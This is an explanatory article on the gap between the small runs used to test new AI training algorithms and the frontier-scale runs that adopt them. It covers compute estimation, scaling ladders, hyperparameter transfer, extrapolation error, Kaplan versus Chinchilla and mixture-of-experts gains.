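# How far below frontier scale new AI training algorithms are tested before adoption

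## What is the gap between testing and using a training algorithm?

AI models such as those behind chatbots get their abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large body of data. The term "training algorithm" is used broadly here to mean any part of the training recipe except the amount of computing power. That includes the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the numbers), the allocation of data, the numerical format the chips use for arithmetic, and the method of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

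Researchers usually test a new training algorithm in small, cheap runs before anyone uses it in a large one, mostly because large runs are expensive. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost about $490 million. A developer who tries an unproven algorithm in a run of that size risks wasting much of that money.

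The gap between testing and use is the difference in size between the small runs that test an algorithm and the large run that eventually uses it. Published figures range from about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to less than two because they refer to different tests. The higher figure is measured from the first experiment that showed an idea working, and the lower one from the last experiment before a developer adopted it.

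### Counting the compute of a training run

A language model's parameters start as random numbers. During training, the model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The training program measures the prediction's error, called the loss, and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to it. The optimizer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This cycle repeats with new batches of text until the data or the budget runs out.

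Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the natural measure of a run's size is the number of these operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which is a speed, the number of operations a chip can do each second. A small cluster running for a year can perform as many FLOP as a large cluster running for a week.

For language models a simple rule gives the total:

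training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much computation, adding another 4. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but routes each token through only a few of them, so the parameters in the others are not active and don't count.

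The original Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models still build on, can serve as an example. It had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6×10^18 FLOP. The documentation in Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the compute layer by layer and gets 7.0×10^18. Most of the difference comes from some 60 million parameters in lookup tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, since a lookup requires no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8×10^18. Either estimate is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

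When a developer does not publish parameter and token counts, training compute can instead be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the run achieved. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the equivalent of one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Using a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilization of 30%, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilization is often a guess.

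These totals usually cover only the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. They leave out failed attempts and earlier experiments, which are counted separately as research compute. Epoch AI also counts an operation in a coarse numerical format the same as one in a fine format, so a new, coarser format can save a developer a lot of time and money without changing the FLOP total.

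### Some runs to measure against

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five well-known language models. The last column is simple arithmetic on the estimates.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9×10^21 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.1 |
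| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4×10^24 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 0 |

The figure for Llama 3 405B is more reliable than the one for Grok 4. Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B for Epoch AI to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. The Grok 4 figure depends largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from its previous model, Grok 3.

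The developers of many closed models publish neither size nor data, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Revisions can change an estimate by more than that. One of Epoch AI's lists gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and another gives 2.1×10^26, a difference of half an order of magnitude. Any gap that involves a closed model is therefore uncertain by about that much, which is too imprecise for a decimal place to mean much, and disagreements about the experiments can add further uncertainty.

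A search found no Epoch AI estimate of training compute for any closed model released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Informal guesses for the biggest 2026 models go a little above 10^27 FLOP. Models of that size would not be surprising, since the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. One year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is still the safer reference point because this figure is an extrapolation.

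### The first-test gap and the last-test gap

Both gaps compare the run that adopts an algorithm with an earlier, smaller run. They take the logarithm of the ratio, so that each factor of ten counts as one:

first-test gap = log10 (compute of the adopting run ÷ compute of the run that first showed the algorithm to work)

last-test gap = log10 (compute of the adopting run ÷ compute of the largest test before adoption)

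Suppose a researcher first shows that an algorithm works in a run of 10^19 FLOP. Other people try it at larger sizes, and a developer tests it at 10^24 FLOP before using it in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The first-test gap is log10(10^26 ÷ 10^19) = 7, and the last-test gap is log10(10^26 ÷ 10^24) = 2. In this case, it is accurate to say both that the algorithm came out of an experiment ten million times smaller than the final run and that the developer had checked it at 1% of full scale.

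A large first-test gap means that people with little compute can make discoveries that end up in the largest models. The last-test gap reflects the adopter's risk, because it measures how far the developer had to extrapolate when it committed to the final run. With a last-test gap of two, a hundred tests of that size use as much compute as the final run, while with a gap of four, a developer could run thousands of tests with the same compute. The last-test gap can never be larger than the first-test gap, and the two are equal when nobody tested the algorithm at a larger size between the first test and the final run.

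Even with the definitions fixed, people can disagree about how much compute to count for the first test. For the original Transformer, Epoch AI lists 7.4×10^18 FLOP, the compute used to train a single model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives 4.0×10^19 FLOP because it counts every model trained for the Transformer paper, including those trained only to test the effect of removing a component. The first-test gap between the original Transformer and Llama 3 405B, which is also a Transformer, is 6.7 orders of magnitude with the single run and 6.0 with the sum. The single run fits the definition better, since the aim is to find the size at which the algorithm worked. The sum is a better guide to how much compute the research used, although it leaves out failed experiments that never reached the paper.

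Barnett also points out that validating an innovation at scale may take much more compute than introducing it, and that his figures may miss this follow-up work. So the figures are evidence about the gap between an algorithm's first test and its use, but they can't settle how large the gap is between its last test and its use.

### Which large run is the yardstick?

The other end of the ratio, frontier scale, is harder to define. It can mean the size of the adopting developer's own largest run or of the world's largest, either at the time or now.

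If DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had last tested a method at 3.4×10^22 FLOP before using it in DeepSeek-V3, the last-test gap would be two orders of magnitude. (The test is invented; the other figures are Epoch AI's.) But DeepSeek-V3 used far less compute than the largest run in Epoch AI's list up to then, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25 FLOP. The same test would be 3.2 orders of magnitude below that run and 4.2 below Grok 4, which came out seven months after DeepSeek-V3.

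The comparison date matters even more over longer periods. When the Transformer appeared in June 2017, the largest training run in the same list was a Google translation system from the year before, at 6.6×10^21 FLOP. The Transformer experiment was about three orders of magnitude below that, and it is 7.8 orders below Grok 4. Nearly five of those 7.8 orders come from later growth in the largest runs, not from the inventors' caution or lack of compute. At the current growth rate, which Epoch AI puts at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, any fixed experiment falls another two orders behind the frontier in about three years.

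Readers can check a claim like "researchers test new algorithms at a millionth of frontier scale" only if it names the frontier run and gives a date. The adopter's own run at the time of adoption is usually the sensible comparison, because that is the run a failure of the algorithm would have harmed. The world's largest run is better for judging whether a small laboratory's results matter to the leading ones. Today's frontier is useful for asking whether an old result still holds at sizes nobody could reach when it was new.

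### What the tests are trying to measure

Developers need a test to measure how much better the new algorithm is, and they usually express this in compute also. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one's performance. If the old algorithm needs 3×10^21 FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10^21, the gain is 3.

The term comes from a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues. A 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter calls the same thing a "compute efficiency gain" and explains it with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, the vertical axis shows capability, and each recipe has a rising line. A better recipe's line is further to the left, and the horizontal distance between the two lines is the gain. With a threefold gain, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or use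 the same compute to train a better model that would have needed three times as much under the old recipe.

The lines need not be parallel. The gain can grow with scale, or shrink until the new algorithm is no better than the old one or even worse. The essay cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones. Developers run larger tests for this reason. If the lines were always parallel, a gain of 3 at 10^19 FLOP would still be a gain of 3 at 10^26, and the smallest experiment that gave a clear reading would be enough.

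Forecasters of AI progress care about the gap because the size of a useful experiment determines how many a laboratory can run with a fixed amount of compute. With 10^27 FLOP, a laboratory can run a million experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, but only a hundred of 10^25 FLOP. AI systems that do research could speed up progress a great deal without any new chips if the smaller experiments are informative enough. If testing an idea takes one of the larger experiments, these systems would have far more ideas than they had the compute to test.

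## How do developers test a new algorithm before a large run?

Developers usually test new algorithms in stages so they can reject most of them without using much compute. They try each idea in a small training run, then compare the promising ones with the existing recipe at several larger sizes. They fit curves to the results, extend them to the size of the planned model, and do a bigger trial run before settling on the recipe for the final run.

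Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that the most important part of the work was a cycle of coming up with an idea, proving it at different sizes and working out what went wrong. He said people had long lists of ideas, and the hard part was choosing which to pursue on very imperfect information. He did not say how large the tests were. His own work had mostly been on making finished models run efficiently, with some on training.

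### The cheap first run

The first test runs can be tiny. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search for new architectures that starts with models of 14 million parameters and advances a set share of the designs to 31 million, then 70 million. Training a 14-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a conventional ratio, takes about 2×10^16 FLOP, which is more than ten orders of magnitude less than Grok 4's training compute.

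Researchers usually judge these runs by loss, because models this small fail nearly every benchmark. In Delphi, a set of test models from the open project Marin, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP even while the probabilities the models assign to answers improve smoothly, according to the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) get around this by using small models to predict a larger model's loss on a specific task, then using that loss to predict its score.

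Developers disagree about how small a useful test can be. Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in 2026, found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues attribute results like this to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run, such as the learning rate (how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step). They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. When they tried 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they saw a rough curve, and with 256 they got an accurate one.

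Small models were more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. The extra search is practical because a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. The results show that tiny models behave in an orderly way when researchers tune them properly, but the largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, so they don't show that the better of two recipes at 4 million parameters will still be better at 23 billion.

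### The scaling ladder and its cost

An idea that passes its first test goes onto a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size. Reflection gives an unusually complete account of its ladder. The company was preparing to train Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. That run would take about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The test models ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters.

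Within each comparison, Reflection kept the number of tokens per active parameter constant, so a model twice the size trained on twice as many tokens and took four times the compute. If the ladder used the same ratio as the final run, the 6-billion-parameter model took about 1/15 of Beam's compute and the 300-million-parameter model about 1/6,000. A 0.5-billion-parameter model, the size below which Reflection found little signal, would take about 1/2,000.

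The small runs also have to repeat data about as often as the final run. Beam trained on its data 1.73 times on average, and on the code 2.3 times. A small model needs so few tokens that it would never see the same text twice, so a recipe that works badly on repeated data would look fine on the ladder. Reflection solved this by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the length of each test, so that every model repeated its data about as often as Beam would.

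The cost of a ladder is easy to work out. Suppose a developer runs the old and the new recipe at 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the final run's compute:

2 × (0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.0222

The whole ladder uses about 2.2% as much compute as the final run, which would cost about $11 million for a run as expensive as Grok 4. The two runs at 1/100 of full size account for 90% of that compute, and adding a pair at 1/10 would raise the total to 22%. Testing the next idea takes 1.1%, because the developer can reuse the old recipe's results. A developer with research compute equal to one final run could therefore test about 90 ideas at up to 1/100 of full size, provided that one run per size is enough.

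### Carrying settings up from small models

One run per size is enough only if the developer already knows good hyperparameters. Trying ten learning rates at every size would bring the ladder's compute back up to 22%. Reusing the old recipe's settings takes less compute, but it can make a good idea look bad. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for testing architectures at five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, supports both approaches. Developers can reuse the baseline's settings, which can work when the new architecture is similar to the baseline, or try four to six model sizes at each budget and search for new learning rates and batch sizes.

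Hyperparameter transfer means tuning a small model and using the resulting settings on a large one. Copying the settings unchanged often fails because the best values change with model size. The best-known solution is muP (maximal update parametrization), which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

In a layer that is n units wide, each output is a sum of n products, each a weight times an input. A training step changes all n weights, and because the changes tend to push the output in the same direction, their effects add up. If the width doubles and the learning rate stays the same, each step moves the output about twice as far. A learning rate that worked for the narrow model can therefore make the wider one unstable.

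With Adam, the most common optimizer, muP sets the learning rate of these internal layers in inverse proportion to their width. It has related rules for the random starting weights and the output layer. Each training step then changes a layer's output by about the same amount at any width, so the best base learning rate is close to the same for narrow and wide models. A developer tunes that base rate, the scale of the starting weights and a few multipliers on a narrow model, then uses the rules to calculate the values for the large model. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, transfer less reliably because they depend on how much data the model sees relative to its size.

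Larger models are wider and also train on more tokens. Marin's recipe for Delphi corrects for the extra tokens by multiplying the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For Delphi's largest run, on 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

Reflection instead searched for the best learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) on its smaller models, then fitted formulas that predict the best values from model size, number of training tokens and batch size. According to Lourie and colleagues, many such methods work reasonably well, probably because large models are less sensitive to their settings. A slightly wrong learning rate does less harm at 100 billion parameters than at 10 million.

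### Turning a loss into a gain

With well-tuned runs in hand, the developer can convert differences in loss into compute. Reflection trains the old recipe at each size and fits a scaling law to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The constants a and b set how high the curve is above c and how quickly it falls. Reflection uses this curve to find how much compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss L as the new one. Dividing that by the compute the new recipe used gives the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain, which Reflection calls compute efficiency.

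A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the measurement is to small differences in loss. If the old recipe's loss is L = 1.5 + (C/10^20)^−0.1, where C is training compute in FLOP, a run of 10^20 FLOP ends at a loss of 2.50. If a new recipe reaches 2.46 with the same compute, the old one would need 1.5×10^20 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 1.5. The curve is so flat that a 1.6% lower loss is equivalent to 50% more compute.

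A small error in the loss therefore becomes a large error in the gain. Reflection treats a gain or loss in compute efficiency as real only if it exceeds 5%, since random variation between runs can produce smaller ones. On the invented curve, 5% corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.005. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the standardized "wind tunnel" experiments for Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, predict final loss to within 0.01, which is equivalent to about 10% of compute on the same curve. *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, from MIT EECS, gives guidelines that put the best achievable error at about 4%. That may be accurate enough for planning a budget, but on this curve it would hide a nearly threefold gain.

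Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves compute efficiency across the sizes on the ladder and does not make training less stable or worsen the model's results on other tests. The company applied the same standard to changes in the training recipe, the data and the numerical format.

### Why the error grows with distance

The ladder measures the gain only at sizes smaller than the final run, so if the gain changes with size, the developer has to extend the trend to the final run. The simplest method is to plot the logarithm of the gain against the logarithm of compute and continue the line. If the slope of that line is uncertain by s per order of magnitude, the forecast d orders of magnitude beyond the ladder is uncertain by about s × d.

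Suppose the gain is 2 at the top of the ladder and s is 0.1.

| Distance to the final run (d) | Uncertainty in log10 of the gain (s × d) | As a factor | Plausible gain in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.0 |

At a distance of two, the new recipe looks better across the whole range. At a distance of four, it might be five times as efficient as the old one or might need 25% more compute, and the developer can't tell from the ladder which is true.

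Random variation alone would not make s that large. With three sizes an order of magnitude apart and a 5% error in the gain at each, the slope is uncertain by about 0.015, which adds up to only about 15% even four orders of magnitude away. The bigger risk is that the line bends beyond the last test. Douglas said in the interview that nobody knows whether a trend will hold, and that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale. Patel suggested that there are many failed runs behind every smooth curve in a published report, and Douglas agreed that many other lines tail off.

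Even when a ladder has no bend, several quite different curves may fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, reanalysed four published ladders and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returned. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest tested compute. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. These are the extremes, and they differ partly because the standard method didn't find the best fit. But on an artificial ladder, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

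Holding tokens per parameter constant, as Reflection does, can add to the ambiguity. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a scaling law meant to separate the effects of model size and data becomes unstable when the two grow in proportion. Reflection avoids this problem by fitting loss to total compute only, but its curve then applies only to the ratio it tested.

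Extrapolation can still work very well. Marin fitted its Delphi scaling law to runs of up to 3×10^20 FLOP and published a forecast for a 10^23 FLOP run in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. Marin's method seems to have mattered a great deal. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi's seven larger runs. The standard scaling-law fit had an average error of 0.149, eight times the error of Marin's own forecast. The most accurate method had an error of about 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP and 0.032 at 10^23.

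Choosing between two recipes is harder than forecasting one, because the developer must estimate the difference between two curves. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers that rescale the signal before each sublayer (pre-norm) with ones that rescale it after (post-norm). When they fitted a separate value of c, the loss that no amount of compute removes, for each design, they predicted that post-norm would eventually reach a lower loss at sizes beyond those they tested. When they assumed that both designs had the same c, they predicted that pre-norm would keep the lower loss. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had measured.

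### What GPT-4 showed

The best-known forecast of this kind is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where OpenAI said it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. To predict the final loss, OpenAI fitted a curve of the same form as Reflection's to smaller models and extended it to GPT-4's size. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any results from the run, and described the prediction as highly accurate.

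OpenAI trained the smaller models with the same methodology as GPT-4, so it was predicting the result of one fixed recipe. The report does not describe using the curve to choose between two recipes, so the result is not proof that a developer can test a new algorithm at 1/10,000 of full size. OpenAI had also put much of the project's effort into building methods that behaved predictably at larger scales, and a new algorithm may not behave that way. Even a predictable recipe can be worse than the alternative. Delphi has the same limitation, because its models all share one recipe.

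### The trial run and the frozen recipe

With a larger trial run, the developer doesn't have to extrapolate as far. The run can also reveal problems that tests of single changes miss, because two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other. Reflection periodically combined many proposed changes and trained the next-largest model on its ladder with all of them. If the result matched the projection, the combined recipe became the baseline for later tests.

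Some developers release their trial models. Arcee, which trains open-weight models, built Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini as products. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), it also used them to validate the data pipeline, architecture, training recipe and infrastructure for its largest model, Trinity Large.

Douglas also said that a team working only at small scale may keep finding efficiency gains while gradually moving to a recipe that no longer scales. He said teams therefore have to keep doing large runs, even though the same compute could be used for many small experiments.

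Once the trial succeeds, the developer freezes the recipe, because the forecast applies only to the recipe tested in the ladder. Sometimes developers have to change it during the final run anyway. When Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss repeatedly spiked, so the team tightened a limit on the size of each update after about 56,000 steps, added another safeguard at around 72,000, and later put an extra normalization step into the architecture. After changes like these, developers can no longer use the final loss to check the forecast for the original recipe.

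## How does an algorithm's advantage change with scale?

A gain measured on a scaling ladder carries over unchanged to the final run only if, as compute increases, the losses of the old and new recipes fall at the same rate. If the new recipe's loss falls faster, its gain grows with scale and a small test understates it. A new recipe can even do worse than the old one in every small test and still do better at full scale.

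### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose both recipes approach the same floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes. With C for training compute, the loss above that floor is:

old recipe: aC^(−b)

new recipe: a′C^(−b′)

The exponents b and b′ set how fast each loss falls. To find the gain, take a run of the old recipe with compute C and ask how much compute, C′, the new recipe needs to reach the same loss. Setting a′C′^(−b′) equal to aC^(−b) and solving gives C′ = (a′/a)^(1/b′) × C^(b/b′). The gain is C divided by C′:

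gain = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

If the exponents match, C is raised to the power of zero, so the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute if b′ is larger than b and shrinks if b′ is smaller.

C in this formula is the old recipe's compute. A developer planning a run with the new recipe knows that run's compute instead. If C stands for the new run's compute, the same gain is (a/a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1). The two formulas give different results for the same value of C, which matters when the gain is large.

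In this invented example, the old recipe's loss is again 1.5 + (C/10^20)^−0.1, and the new recipe's is 1.5 + (C/10^20)^−0.125. Each gain below is for a run of the new recipe at the size in the first column.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old recipe's loss | New recipe's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.32 |
| 10^20 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 3.2 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 10 |
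| 10^26 | 1.75 | 1.68 | 32 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the old recipe needs only a third of the new one's compute, so a developer who tested only at that size would probably drop the new recipe. The new recipe is also worse at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, but its gain rises from 0.18 at 10^17 to 0.32 at 10^18 and 0.56 at 10^19. A developer who plotted the three gains could extrapolate that the recipes would cross near 10^20 FLOP.

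All this assumes that both recipes level off at the same loss. If the old recipe levels off at a higher loss, then once the new one gets below that level, no amount of compute lets the old one catch up, and the gain has no finite value.

### A 22,000-fold gain and its parts

The best-known estimate of past progress treats gains as independent of scale. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

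Ho later acknowledged weaknesses in this kind of estimate in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. He had modelled progress as depending only on time, which implies that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data in any given year. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval around the central estimate of 3× a year runs from 1.5× to 64×.

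Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual changes behind the total. (Figures here are from the latest version, which differs from the first.) They swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, gave 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×. Replacing the older SGD optimizer with AdamW gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the signal before each sublayer instead of after it.

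The combined gain from several changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× predicted by multiplying the separate results. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The combined gain was 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping out one part then makes that part look more important than it was.

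This shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. By either method, the tested changes explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brings the total to about 76×, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000×.

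### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues then examined whether changes whose gain grows with compute could explain the missing factor. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best results of each family. They set the floor of both curves at a loss of 1.9.

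The Transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9× at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29× at 2.5 above it.

A Transformer without the four post-2017 changes had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat that as the same as 0.093 and conclude that the changes give a roughly constant gain. If the difference is real, the gain would rise by about 11% with each tenfold increase in scale.

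Extending the curves to the size of notable 2017 training runs gives an LSTM-to-Transformer gain of about 77×. This is reasonably close to the 60× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the change, and somewhat above the 20× to 50× that Sanderson and colleagues estimate at around 10^19 FLOP.

For 2023, when Gundlach and colleagues put the typical budget of a notable model at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the reconstruction has these parts:

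| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with model size and data set by the older "Kaplan" rule | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan to "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other tested changes, plus mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | Assumed not to |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

Gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and it is natural to divide the credit by share of the total logarithm. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360× gain in the reconstruction. They would account for 72% of the 22,000× gain from Ho and colleagues, with the remaining factor of 6.5 unexplained.

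The gain also depends on whether 1.3×10^22 FLOP is the old algorithm's compute or the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the old algorithm's compute, but under that definition their fits give only about 230× for the first two rows combined. Using the Transformer's compute instead gives about 1,400×, close to the published 1,309×, so the published figures must refer to a Transformer run of that size.

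At 10^16 FLOP, the same reconstruction gives a total gain of only about 20×. Someone who trained only tiny models would have seen very little of the progress that the largest developers saw over the same years.

### How small runs misled the Kaplan rule

In the second row of the table, researchers drew the wrong lesson from small experiments, and others may have applied it to large ones. For a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a big model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to find the best split. They concluded that when the budget grows tenfold, the model should become 5.4 times bigger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the work with a family of models that included one named Chinchilla, and found that the model and the text should each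 grow about threefold.

Later researchers traced much of the error to effects that are large in small models and fade in big ones. Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's parameters without those in the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers. This omission is serious in small models. For example, the narrowest Transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are 32 units wide with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table alone holds 1.6 million parameters, nearly the whole model. The table grows more slowly than the rest of the network, so when the total doubles, the part outside the table more than doubles. Anyone who counts only that part will overestimate how fast models should grow.

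The learning-rate warmup, an initial stretch of training in which the optimizer takes smaller steps, added to the problem. Kaplan and colleagues kept its length constant, so it took up a large part of the shortest runs and worsened their results. At small compute budgets, this made small models trained for longer look better. The effect faded as the budget grew, so the best model size seemed to rise faster with budget than it really did.

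Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the cost of this mistake, on the assumption that the Chinchilla curve is correct. Working it out at several budgets gives the following gains from switching rules:

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 130 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so no test at that size could have shown which rule was better. A developer who, like Reflection, ignores differences under 5% would ignore the 1% difference between them. The upper rows are more reliable than the lower ones because they need less extrapolation. The 3.7× in the reconstruction is the gain from the correction for a developer who had followed the Kaplan rule closely, and it's unclear how many did.

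### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models. They assumed a constant 2× gain over dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Two scaling studies suggest that the gain is larger and depends on scale.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared mixture-of-experts designs using more than 300 models trained at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Ling 2.0. At budgets from about 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, the gain over a dense model rose with compute for every design tested. The paper's formula predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts on each token. Its coefficients imply that this gain grows by roughly a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

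They checked the prediction by training a pilot model for Ling 2.0, with 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The pilot used less than a seventh of the compute and finished with a slightly lower loss. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the pilot took about 5×10^21 FLOP, a little over one order of magnitude more than the largest run in the ladder. This is only one pair of models, but testing a prediction beyond the fitted range gives better evidence than a good fit within it.

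*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reports even larger gains of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP, which is growth of about 15% per order of magnitude. The models tested had at most 3.7 billion parameters in total, only a small part of them active, so the runs went up to about 10^20 FLOP. The 40× figure is therefore extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

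The two studies agree that the gain rises slowly, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of three or more. Aidan Clark and colleagues (2022) had earlier concluded that mixture-of-experts models would lose their advantage as they grew, and fall behind dense models above about a trillion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to the use of 130 billion training tokens for every model, regardless of size. On a fixed amount of text, the largest models of both kinds end up badly undertrained, which hurts mixture-of-experts models more because they need more training before they do well. When Krajewski and colleagues let the amount of text grow with the budget, the dense models never caught up.

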